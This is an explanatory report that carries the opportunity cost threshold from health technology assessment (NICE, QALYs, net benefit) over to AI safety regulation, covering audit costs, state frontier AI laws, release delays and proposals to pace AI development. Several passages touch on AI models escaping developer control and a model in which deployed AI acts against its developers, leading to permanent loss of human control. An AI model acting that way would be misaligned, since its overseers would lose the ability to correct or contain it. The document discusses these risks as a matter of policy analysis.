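# Opportunity cost thresholds in AI safety regulation

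## What an opportunity cost threshold is

An opportunity cost threshold is a test of whether something is worth paying for when the money has to come out of other useful work. Something passes only if its estimated benefit is greater than that of the work it would displace. Economists developed the test in health technology assessment (HTA), the formal appraisal of whether a treatment is worth its cost to a health service. Governments now face a similar decision with artificial intelligence (AI). They can require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, or to wait before releasing them, but each requirement uses money and skilled people that could go elsewhere.

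Opportunity cost here means the benefit that resources would have produced in the best use they were taken from. If a hospital buys a drug for £30,000, the opportunity cost is the health that other patients would have gained from that money, which can't be determined from the price alone.

The clearest working example is the threshold used by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which appraises treatments for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. NICE does not set the NHS budget. When its committees recommend a medicine, local NHS bodies normally have three months to fund it, which they do by cutting back on something else. NICE cannot choose which services are cut back, and *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* (Lomas, Ochalek and Faria) points out that it cannot identify the likely ones either.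 Services rarely close outright. Instead, waiting times lengthen, care becomes less thorough, and some people stop seeking it. The patients who gain from a new medicine are easy to identify but those who lose are not, and the threshold is a way to include their losses in the calculation.

### QALYs and the cost-effectiveness ratio

To compare a cancer drug with a hip operation, NICE needs a common measure of health. It uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which it defines as one year of life in perfect health. Two years at half of full health also count as one QALY. To score a state of health, researchers ask patients about things like mobility, pain and anxiety, then convert the answers into a number that reflects how the UK public values that state. Full health scores 1, a state as bad as being dead scores 0, and a few states score below 0.

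POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the example of Helen, a 55-year-old with a long-term illness. Without treatment, she would live three more years with a quality-of-life score of 0.61, a total of 1.83 QALYs. With treatment, she would live five years with a score of 0.97, a total of 4.85. The treatment gains her 3.02 QALYs because she lives longer and in better health.

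The cost-effectiveness ratio is the extra cost divided by the extra benefit. If Helen's treatment costs £60,000 more than leaving her untreated, the ratio is about £19,900 per QALY. Both the extra cost and the extra benefit depend on what would happen otherwise, so the same drug can have very different ratios. If Helen would otherwise take an older drug that costs £10,000 and gains her 2.5 QALYs, the new one adds only 0.52 QALYs for an extra £50,000, and its ratio rises to about £96,000 per QALY. NICE counts costs that fall on the NHS and social services, but not lost working time.

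### The net benefit formula

A ratio of £19,900 per QALY is neither good nor bad until there is something to hold it against. That is the job of the threshold, which is the cost at which the displaced activities would have produced one unit of benefit. NICE accepts this definition in its manual, where it writes that the right ceiling for the ratio is "the opportunity cost of programmes displaced by new, more costly technologies". With a threshold in hand, an appraiser can work out the net benefit, meaning the benefit gained minus the benefit displaced, in the same unit:

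**Net benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ threshold)**

Suppose a drug costs £30,000 more than existing care and gains one QALY. If the care it displaces would have produced one QALY for every £15,000, the figure the UK health department has used in its impact assessments, the same money would have produced two QALYs elsewhere. Funding the drug therefore causes a net loss of one QALY, equivalent to a year of healthy life. The patient who takes the drug still gains the full benefit shown in its trial, but other patients lose twice as much.

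For any treatment that improves health, checking that net benefit is positive is algebraically the same as checking that the ratio is below the threshold. Appraisers still have reasons to prefer net benefit. A ratio doesn't show scale, since a treatment at £10,000 per QALY could add one QALY or ten thousand. Negative ratios are also ambiguous, since −£5,000 per QALY can mean a treatment that is cheaper and better or one that is more expensive and worse. *Net Health Benefits*, the paper that introduced the approach, proposed it because statisticians had trouble putting margins of error on ratios.

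The result also depends heavily on the threshold. NICE now uses a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, after the government raised it in 2026, and asks for net benefit at both ends. The drug in the example has a net loss of 0.2 QALYs at £25,000 and a net gain of 0.14 at £35,000. Only the assumption about what the money would have achieved elsewhere changes; the trial evidence and price stay the same.

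The same calculation works for a policy. In *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of pay-for-performance in primary care in the UK*, Pandya, Doran and colleagues (2018) applied it to a scheme that paid family doctors about £1.4 billion a year for meeting quality targets. They estimated that continuing the scheme cost £49,362 per QALY gained. At a threshold of £30,000, each QALY gained displaced about 1.6 QALYs elsewhere; at £13,000, it displaced about 3.8. They concluded that the NHS should redesign the scheme or pursue alternatives, and found that with payments 36 per cent lower and the same effect on deaths, it would have cost less than £30,000 per QALY. The estimated effect on deaths was uncertain, with a margin of error that ran from a useful fall to a slight rise. AI safety requirements are more like this scheme than like a drug, because they too are rules that work (if they work) by changing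 what professionals do.

### Willingness to pay is a different number

A QALY can also be valued with a willingness-to-pay threshold, which is the most that people or governments would pay for one unit of benefit, regardless of what that spending displaces. Researchers estimate it from surveys or from the extra pay that workers accept for riskier jobs. Governments use the same kind of evidence to set the value of a statistical life, the sum they place on preventing one expected death. In *Supply-side cost-effectiveness thresholds*, Sampson, Zamora and colleagues (2022) use the labels "demand-side" for willingness to pay and "supply-side" for opportunity cost, though they admit the labels are awkward.

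In Britain the two numbers are far apart. The Treasury's guidance for appraising public spending values a QALY at £70,000, and POST cautions against comparing that figure directly with NICE's range because they measure different things. A drug that costs £40,000 per QALY is well below the Treasury's figure, but paying for it from a fixed budget that produces a QALY for £15,000 gives up about 2.7 QALYs for each one gained. Valuing health more highly doesn't change this, because the same value applies to the QALYs lost.

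A high willingness to pay supports a bigger budget. Lomas and colleagues divide the Treasury's earlier figure of £60,000 by £15,000 to estimate, roughly, that each extra pound spent on the NHS buys health that people value at about four pounds. That is a strong argument to put to a finance minister, but it gives an appraiser who has no power over the budget no reason to approve the £40,000 drug.

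A body like NICE can also simply adopt a number. Lomas and colleagues call this a policy threshold and warn that it may not match the opportunity cost. NICE's own range is an example. It came from judgement in NICE's early years, when nobody had measured what NHS spending achieved at the margin, according to *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative, Not Informative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026). NICE doesn't treat the range as a strict cutoff. Above £25,000 per QALY, its committees look harder at how certain the evidence is and at benefits the QALY misses, and above £35,000 they want an increasingly strong case.

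### Three conditions

The rule produces the most benefit overall when the budget is fixed, all benefits are measured in the same unit, and each decision is small relative to the budget. *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1973) illustrates why with a small example in which an agency has 70 units of money and five projects to choose from.

| Project | Benefit | Cost | Benefit per unit of cost |
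|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |

The best plan is to go down the list until the money runs out. Projects 4 and 3 use 50 units, and the remaining 20 pay for two-thirds of project 2, for a total benefit of 180. The agency stops at a ratio of 2.0, which is the threshold. A new project would take its money from project 2, so it has to produce more than two units of benefit per unit of cost. Health economists invert the ratio and quote cost per unit of benefit, which here is 0.5.

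If the budget is not fixed and the agency can get ten more units by asking, project 2 does not have to shrink, and the loss falls on whoever supplied the extra money. Comparing against project 2 then no longer measures the loss, and willingness to pay becomes the better guide. The NHS has a fixed budget, but an American private insurer can raise premiums to cover an expensive drug, and the health losses then fall on people who drop their insurance. An AI company required by law to run tests looks more like the insurer than the NHS, since it can raise more capital or charge its customers more.

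Gains and losses must be measured in the same unit before one can be subtracted from the other. NICE adjusts its unit slightly, counting QALYs at 1.2 or 1.7 times their normal weight when an illness is very severe, and it acknowledges that it may recommend a treatment whose unweighted net benefit is negative. Some of the patients who lose out are also severely ill, and if their QALYs are counted at the normal weight, the policy can reduce even the weighted total it was meant to raise. Effects other than health are harder to include, and some economists prefer to list them separately alongside the QALYs. The problem is worse for AI regulation, because deaths prevented, money saved from cyberattacks and useful products delayed don't start out in a common unit. Someone has to choose one or list the effects without adding them up.

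A project's size matters because the threshold describes only the work nearest the cut-off. Suppose a sixth project needs 40 units and brings 88, a ratio of 2.2. It passes the threshold of 2.0, and the predicted net gain is 8. But project 2 uses only 20 units, so the other 20 must come from project 3, where they bring 2.5 each. The agency gives up 40 from project 2 and 50 from project 3 to gain 88, a net loss of 2.

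Something like this happened with hepatitis C. NICE judged a curative treatment cost-effective, but the NHS could not afford it, because treating everyone eligible would have cost an estimated £772 million. Lomas, Claxton and Martin (2018), in *Resolving the ‘cost-effective but unaffordable’ ‘paradox’*, argue that a treatment can only appear both cost-effective and unaffordable if the threshold fails to reflect the scale of what the treatment displaces. James Lomas reported in the Centre for Public Health in Economics and Business' *Evaluating big investments in healthcare* (2017) that ignoring scale in this case understated the health losses by only around 4 per cent. So a breach of this condition need not invalidate the threshold, at least for a budget as large as the NHS's. A requirement that held back a whole generation of AI models would be a much larger change.

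Weinstein and Zeckhauser also assume that projects are independent, meaning that doing one does not change the value of another. Safety measures easily violate this assumption. For example, a test for dangerous abilities is worth more in a country where somebody has the power to act on a bad result.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

People in AI policy usually use "threshold" in a different sense, to mean a line that triggers a legal duty or power when crossed.

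Some of these lines measure computing power and company size. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that its suggested rules cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and only developers with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. Other lines concern capability, meaning what a model can do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, describes how Anthropic's Mythos model, with its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities unaided, prompted the White House in 2026 to look at reviewing such models before release. (A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.)

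The third kind of threshold is based on the size of a possible harm. The American state bills that CSIS compared define catastrophic risk as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A draft federal bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers in October 2026 uses similar figures. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and that a federal judge would make the decision.

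The threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage determines when a court may step in. TechSpot joked that 49 deaths and $999 million of damage would apparently be fine, but the threshold doesn't put a value on those harms. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per death, a figure that is an accident of drafting and no guide to what anyone should spend to save a life. The threshold also doesn't account for what the public would lose if the model stayed off the market, which an opportunity cost threshold is meant to weigh.

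Opportunity costs can still matter when setting a computing threshold. If a legislator lowered the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ operations, evaluators would have to test many more models. The opportunity cost question is whether those tests would prevent more harm than the same evaluators could prevent by testing the largest models more thoroughly.

### Why apply the rule to AI safety

The reason to try the rule on AI safety requirements is that they use scarce resources. Anthropic's framework alone would require frontier developers to test their models, publish regular risk reports, engage an independent evaluator and secure their whole development environment. It also calls on governments and industry to make sure that evaluators have funding and access to the models. An expert who spends a month on a mandatory report cannot spend that month searching for dangerous behaviour that nobody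 has thought to test for. Chips running required tests are not available for other experiments, and delaying a release delays its benefits, including the security holes that people could have used the model to find and fix. Public money is limited too. A draft US bill would give the government's AI testing centre $100 million a year, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, and a centre with a fixed budget has to leave some tests undone. Much of what a requirement displaces is ordinary commerce, but part of it is safety work. The parallel with the NHS is closest there, because a test that finds dangers can still leave people less safe overall if the staff and computing power it took would have found more of them in other work.

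## Describing a safety requirement and counting its cost

An appraisal starts by describing the requirement precisely enough to estimate its cost. "Developers should have their models audited" is too vague, because the cost depends on which developers the rule covers, how often the audit happens and what the auditor gets to see. Illinois's 2026 law on frontier AI is more specific. According to *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*, a summary by the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, the law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each year, these developers must hire an independent auditor to check that they follow their own safety frameworks, which describe the severe risks of their models and how they will control them.

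Even an enacted law can leave its cost uncertain. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists choices that California still has to make about its frontier AI law, including which companies it should cover and how detailed a safety framework should be. When such a question is unanswered, an appraiser can estimate the cost under each plausible answer and report the range.

The description also has to include the alternatives. American states have already produced several for outside audits. CSIS notes that California requires developers only to disclose whether they used an outside auditor. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a newer California law that creates a voluntary class of state-accredited auditors, whose findings count as relevant evidence if someone later sues the developer. Illinois made audits compulsory. In September 2026, California Governor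 Gavin Newsom asked officials for recommendations on placing auditors inside the companies.

Health appraisers compare each option with the next cheapest one, and appraisers of AI rules should do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that annual audits cost the industry $30 million and catch six serious failings a year, while resident auditors cost $90 million and catch eight. Compared with annual audits, resident auditors cost an extra $60 million to catch two more failings, or $30 million each. Compared with no audits, they cost about $11 million per failing caught, which may look reasonable but hides the higher cost of the last two.

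### What developers already do

The comparator is what developers would do without the new requirement, and by late 2026 they would already be doing a lot. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, covers the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's came first, in September 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), New York deliberately made its law similar, and both states require developers to publish their risk frameworks and report safety incidents to state officials.

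Illinois went further and, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), was the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. Developers must also report a critical incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because the large developers will operate in all of them.

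CSIS found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models covers more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A developer that already assesses those risks for Europe can reuse much of the work if an American rule requires the same assessments.

Some developers have also made voluntary safety commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'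 safety commitments*, listed the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Separately, five developers have agreed to let the federal AI testing centre examine their models before release.

### Only the extra cost counts

Suppose a federal rule requires annual audits from 2028, and an audit costs a developer $3 million. For a company that the Illinois law already covers, the federal rule adds almost no cost and almost no benefit. An opponent who counts the full $3 million and a supporter who credits the rule with every failing the auditors find both ignore what the Illinois law already requires.

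Voluntary promises are harder to handle, because companies can drop them. Suppose the same rule started in 2027, before the Illinois duty begins, and the appraiser thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a company would keep its promise to hire an auditor anyway. The rule then changes what happens only 30 per cent of the time:

**Expected extra cost = (1 − 0.7) × $3 million = $0.9 million**

The expected benefit shrinks by the same proportion, so the ratio of cost to benefit stays the same for the company. For the public, the ratio rises if the government spends $0.5 million per company on enforcement whether or not the company would have complied anyway. The total cost then falls from $3.5 million to $1.4 million, but the benefit falls by a larger proportion, so each unit of benefit costs a third more than it would if no company audited voluntarily.

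A new federal rule can also replace state duties. All three state laws let a developer meet some obligations by complying with an equivalent or stricter federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California and New York this applies only to incident reporting, while in Illinois it also covers safety frameworks and audits. A state agency first has to recognise the federal standard, and the developer has to opt in. Where both happen, the appraiser should subtract the state work that the developer no longer does.

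The comparator can also change during the appraisal. A CSIS analysis running to June 2026 found that a mandatory "kill switch" for shutting down dangerous models had lost support, and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that Newsom proposed emergency shutdown powers for California in November, along with baseline safety standards and compulsory outside oversight. If California adopts the proposal, a federal rule on outside oversight would add much less than it does today. Analysts therefore need to date the comparator and redo the calculation when the law changes.

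### Money, staff, chips and time

A single dollar total doesn't show what a requirement uses up, and some resources are much easier to replace than others.

Money is the easiest cost to count, because a developer can raise more, and the loss then falls on investors and customers. Some of what a company reports as a cost isn't a loss to the public. If customers leave for a rival, the rival gains most of what the company loses, so an appraiser acting for the public should count only the harm to customers who end up with a worse product.

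A wage is a fair measure of what someone's time is worth elsewhere if the company can hire another person at that wage. The company probably can't do that for people who can test a frontier model for dangerous behaviour, because training more of them takes a long time. If a rule takes 1,000 hours from such a team, the payroll cost might be $100,000, but the real loss is what the team would otherwise have found in those hours.

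Computing power has a rental price, which gives a first estimate of what the chips running a required test could have earned elsewhere. Estimates most often leave out time. Waiting for a release mainly hurts people who would have used the model, and a count of compliance hours doesn't include their loss.

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, also count the regulator's own costs, such as the $7.5 million to $15 million a year that a proposed board on children's AI standards would have cost the state of California. They separate administrative costs, such as producing paperwork, from substantive ones, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. Substantive costs can be large. According to one estimate they cite, quality rules add 23 per cent to the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41 per cent to the cost of steel. An estimate of the hours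 spent filling in forms would not include these costs.

### Where compliance estimates come from

Few people have published cost estimates for frontier safety rules, so the available examples come from related areas. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examined the official estimate for risk assessments under California's privacy law, which concern the handling of personal data. After talking to people in industry, the state's economists estimated that each business would spend 120 hours on the work in the first year. At an average wage of $56.40, that came to $6,768 per business. They didn't know how many businesses would be affected, so they calculated totals for a quarter, a half and all of the 52,326 businesses the law covers. The totals ranged from $89 million to $354 million.

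Each step can introduce errors. Rinehart points out that small businesses often hire a consultant, and at a market rate of $148 an hour, the same 120 hours cost $17,760.

Rinehart then tried asking three language models to act as a compliance officer at an affected company and estimate the hours. The table shows their first-year estimates per company for two parts of California's privacy rules and for a federal reporting rule.

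| Rule | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting rule | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that officials may systematically underestimate the burden, but the evidence for that is thin. ChatGPT's estimate for the federal rule is below the official one, and its range for the California risk assessment includes the official figure. Nobody compared any of these numbers with the hours companies worked. The models learned from overlapping text, so agreement between two of them is weak confirmation, and telling a model to play a compliance officer may raise its estimate. The models' estimates for later years are more consistent, and all three are above the official figure for the risk assessment. Rinehart calls the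 estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check.

Separately from any dispute about hours, most of Rinehart's ten-year totals are about ten times too high. For the risk assessment, the official inputs are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. At Rinehart's discount rate of 2 per cent, these come to about $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion over ten years, but Rinehart reports $4 billion to $7 billion.

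The federal rule in the table is closer to frontier safety. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across "between zero and 15 companies". The figure of 333 hours per company comes from dividing by 15. If the total was right but only five companies had qualified, they would have spent an average of 1,000 hours each. Trade groups told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a company that sells cryptocurrency payment systems to shops suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each developer.

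Official paperwork estimates can be wrong in either direction. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 of them and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

The largest claimed error in official cost estimates comes from the economist Casey Mulligan. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* reports Mulligan's 2024 finding that four big regulators left out $16 of costs for every dollar they reported. Other agencies reported about 59 per cent of the expected costs. Mulligan's explanation, that agencies often count clerical work and ignore wider economic effects, is plausible. An appraiser would multiply an official estimate by 17 based on the first finding and by about 1.7 based on the second. None of the four regulators was writing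 rules for frontier AI, so there is no good reason to choose 17.

The people who produce these figures also have a stake in them. The White House was making a case for deregulation. Agencies that want a rule adopted benefit from a low estimate, companies that want it stopped benefit from a high one, and consultants who sell compliance services gain if everyone expects compliance to be difficult. Large developers don't always want the rule stopped, though, because a fixed cost they can absorb may keep smaller rivals out. In that case, they have a reason to understate the cost.

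The dispute over hours hardly matters for the biggest developers. At the $100.61 hourly wage that California's economists used for lawyers, Claude's figure of 1,140 hours would cost about $115,000, or 0.02 per cent of the $500 million in revenue that brings a company under the main duties in Illinois. Multiplying that by Mulligan's factor of 17 gives only 0.4 per cent. The costs that could change a decision are testing, security, staff diverted from research and delay, which paperwork estimates leave out. The first Illinois audits, in 2028, could produce better estimates if the state asks companies to record the money, specialist hours and computing power that each audit takes.

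### Products that nobody builds

Critics of AI regulation argue that all of these estimates omit the largest cost, which is the products that nobody builds. A start-up drops an idea after reading the rules, or an investor puts the money elsewhere, and no one records the loss. O'Keefe and Frazier agree that this cost is harder to observe than compliance spending and could become much larger over time, since lost growth compounds. The White House cites an estimate that expanding federal regulation slowed US economic growth by 0.8 per cent a year between 1980 and 2012, and calculates that the economy would otherwise have been nearly 25 per cent larger.

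The argument is sound, but an appraiser can't use it to get a number for a particular rule. Economy-wide estimates are a poor guide. The White House measures the volume of regulation by counting words such as "shall" and "must", so a duty to file a form counts the same as a ban on a product. GDP also leaves out most of the harm that rules prevent. Comparisons with Europe, which has stricter technology laws and far fewer large technology companies, are weak because America's lead began before those laws and Europe also differs in its languages and capital markets.

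Researchers can measure how many months of use Europeans lost when a developer released the same model later in Europe than in America, although the rules may explain only part of the delay. This method can't detect products that no one released anywhere. Researchers could also compare companies just above Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold with companies just below it, to see whether those above start fewer projects once the law takes effect. But there are so few frontier developers that one company's bad year could outweigh any effect of the law.

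An appraiser also has to avoid counting the same loss twice. The wages in a compliance estimate already roughly reflect the value of what the staff would have produced elsewhere. Adding the full value of the products they would have built counts that work again, because only the value above their wages is an additional loss.

Since the loss is so uncertain, it is probably more useful to ask how large it would need to be to change the decision. If a rule's benefits exceed its counted costs by $200 million a year, the rule is a mistake only if the products it prevents would have been worth over $200 million a year more than they cost to make. A rule requiring government approval before every release could easily cause a loss that large, but it is hard to see how a duty to publish a safety framework could, since it stops nobody from releasing a model.

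### When AI does the compliance work

Compliance costs may fall as AI improves. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future AI systems to run evaluations, compile transparency reports, watch for safety incidents and write disclosures, and they call this automated compliance. Frazier has generally favoured less AI regulation and O'Keefe more, and they suggest the idea could narrow their disagreement.

One proposal is the automatability trigger, a clause that keeps a rule from taking effect until automation has brought the cost of complying below a set level. Suppose a duty takes 1,000 hours of work at $100 an hour, and the legislature sets the trigger at $20,000. Today the duty costs $100,000, so the rule does not take effect. Once AI can do 900 of the hours for $5,000 in computing costs, the remaining 100 hours cost $10,000, the total falls to $15,000, and the rule takes effect. A legislature could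 therefore pass a law early without requiring companies to comply while compliance is expensive, and small companies would not face a cost that only large ones can bear.

Automation can reduce only the part of a requirement's cost that comes from work AI can do. If paperwork is a tenth of the cost, automating all of it saves at most a tenth. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that regulation can stay expensive after many tasks are automated, and they expect larger leftover costs than the law professor Paul Ohm does, who has argued that AI will push compliance costs close to zero. Having an AI system write the report doesn't remove the cost of redesigning an unsafe model or delaying its release. Automation would help most where it frees the specialists whose time is hardest to replace.

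Somebody also has to decide when the trigger has been met. Developers who dislike a rule could insist that the tools aren't ready, and a regulator could accept poor automated reports to bring the rule into force. O'Keefe and Frazier recommend automating the regulator's work as well, which would help with checking the reports. Timing is a more serious problem, because the same progress that makes compliance cheap makes models more dangerous. A developer's newest model may be able to cause serious harm before reliable compliance tools reach the rest of the industry.

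The trigger also differs from an opportunity cost threshold because it depends only on a rule's cost and ignores its benefit. A rule that costs $10 million a year and prevents $50 million of harm a year is worth having immediately, since it yields a net gain of $40 million a year. A trigger that delayed the rule until its cost fell to $1 million a year would lose that $40 million in every year of waiting, to save $9 million a year. A legislature that wants to use triggers would do better to set each one according to the harm the rule is expected to prevent, so that a rule against a large danger takes effect while it is still expensive.

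## The cost of delaying a model or moving computing power to safety

When a rule makes a developer wait before releasing a model, people lose whatever the new model would have done for them beyond what they can do already. The simplest estimate multiplies that loss by the length of the wait:

**Cost of delay = length of the wait in years × extra yearly value of the new model**

Suppose a new model is worth $100 billion a year more to the public than the models already on sale (an invented figure). A 60-day delay would then cost the public 60/365 of that, or about $16 billion.

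How much users lose when a model is delayed depends on whether other companies must wait too. If one company waits while a rival sells a model that is nearly as good, users lose only the small difference between the two, but if a law holds back every company, they lose the whole improvement. The public therefore loses more from a sixty-day delay under a general rule than under one company's promise.

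A delay can cost much more if it also holds up later models. Suppose a developer releases a new model every year, and each adds another $100 billion a year. If only the first of five has to wait 60 days, the cost is $16 billion. If all five have to wait but the developer can build the next model in the meantime, each arrives 60 days late and the total is about $82 billion. If the developer can't start on the next model until the wait is over, the delays add up, so the fifth model arrives 300 days late and the total is about $247 billion. Whether the developer can build the next model during the wait can therefore matter more than the length of the wait.

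The formula leaves out two effects. A delay postpones a model's harms as well as its benefits, and testers may find faults in the meantime, so an appraiser should count the postponed harms and any faults found in the rule's favor. A delay can also let a less careful rival take the lead, which raises the chance of a disaster without changing the value of the service anyone receives today.

### What medicine learned from approval delays

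Economists have much more experience estimating the cost of delaying new drugs than AI models. Until 1962, an American company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. That year, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, had caused thousands of severe birth defects, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked and wait for the FDA to approve it.

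The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated what the change in drug law cost patients. Using data from before the law, Peltzman built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market, and used it to estimate how many would have appeared without the law. The model predicted little change, but the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman valued the missing drugs using the demand for earlier ones, and subtracted what patients saved by buying fewer useless drugs. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions.

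*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compares the United States with Britain, which had looser rules, to separate the law's effect from other changes in the 1960s. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, the law explains roughly a twofold fall, which is still large but much less than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

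In 1992 Congress sped up drug review by letting the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales to estimate that earlier access was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and manufacturers, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 life years. They also estimated the harm from drugs that were submitted under the faster system and later withdrawn for safety reasons, with an extreme upper limit of 56,000 life years lost. Even at that limit, the estimated gains from faster review exceed the losses.

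Their life years, though, are a sum of money divided by a willingness-to-pay figure, since both ends of the range come to $100,000 per life year. They are not a count of patients who lived longer, so an appraiser with a fixed budget couldn't treat them as measured health.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that companies were more likely to withdraw a drug later if the FDA had approved it in the two months before its review deadline. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, AI rules that give evaluators a fixed number of days could create a similar risk, because reviewers who are running out of time may approve models they would otherwise have questioned.

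The drug studies could weigh speed against safety because the FDA had approved hundreds of drugs, and a company can withdraw one that turns out to be harmful. There are few frontier models to compare, and withdrawing a model that has already escaped its developer's control may not undo the harm.

### Proposals for slowing AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing down so that work on preventing risks could keep up with AI's abilities. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines federal legislation that includes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much stronger new model to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

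Unlike a deployment delay, this rule would let the developer sell the model straight away, so customers would lose nothing at first, but it would slow research. If the new model would make research 25 per cent faster, going 60 days without it loses 12 days of progress. If it would double the speed, the loss is 30 days. The loss is therefore small when AI contributes little to building AI, and it grows as that contribution grows.

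Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next models by at least six weeks. It plans to use the time to improve the models' alignment and protect them from theft. Separately, it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improve. The formula above estimates the cost of this kind of release delay.

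In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. If six more generations of models lead to a loss of control, six waits would delay it by only 84 days. Even that estimate is generous, because a developer could continue its research with older models during each wait.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, sets out four options in *How to pace the US frontier*.

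| Option | Example | A weakness the group admits |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers | Companies can stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | Buys most of its time while models are still weak |
| Older research models | Only models trained at least nine months earlier can help with AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
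| Risk limit | Less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month | Depends on assessors' judgement, which companies will try to influence |

The group would start with the simplest option and move towards the risk limit, which it considers the best if governments can run it well. It advises choosing only one of the two middle options. Under the minimum shares, companies would have to publish their safety research, because a regulator can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more powerful. A company that passed off the second kind as safety research would be giving the results to its competitors.

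A risk limit applies regardless of cost, so it is an alternative to an opportunity cost threshold. The other three options specify how developers use their resources, and an appraiser can try to estimate the cost of each option.

### How safety research reduces danger

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) built a mathematical model of the "takeoff period", which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed.

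At full speed, a developer in the model devotes 45 per cent of its computing power to serving customers, 50 per cent to capability research (making models more powerful) and 5 per cent to safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles the speed of that research, and stronger models speed it up further.

The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and it has two sources. Danger per month comes from having a model in use, since every month gives it new chances to act against its developers. Danger per advance comes from training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability rises, however long that takes. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both:

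**Danger at any moment = (danger per month + danger per advance × speed of advance) × e^(−safety knowledge)**

Adding 0.69 units of knowledge halves the danger. Gan calculates the probability of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−total), where the total is the danger added up over the whole period. A total of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 per cent.

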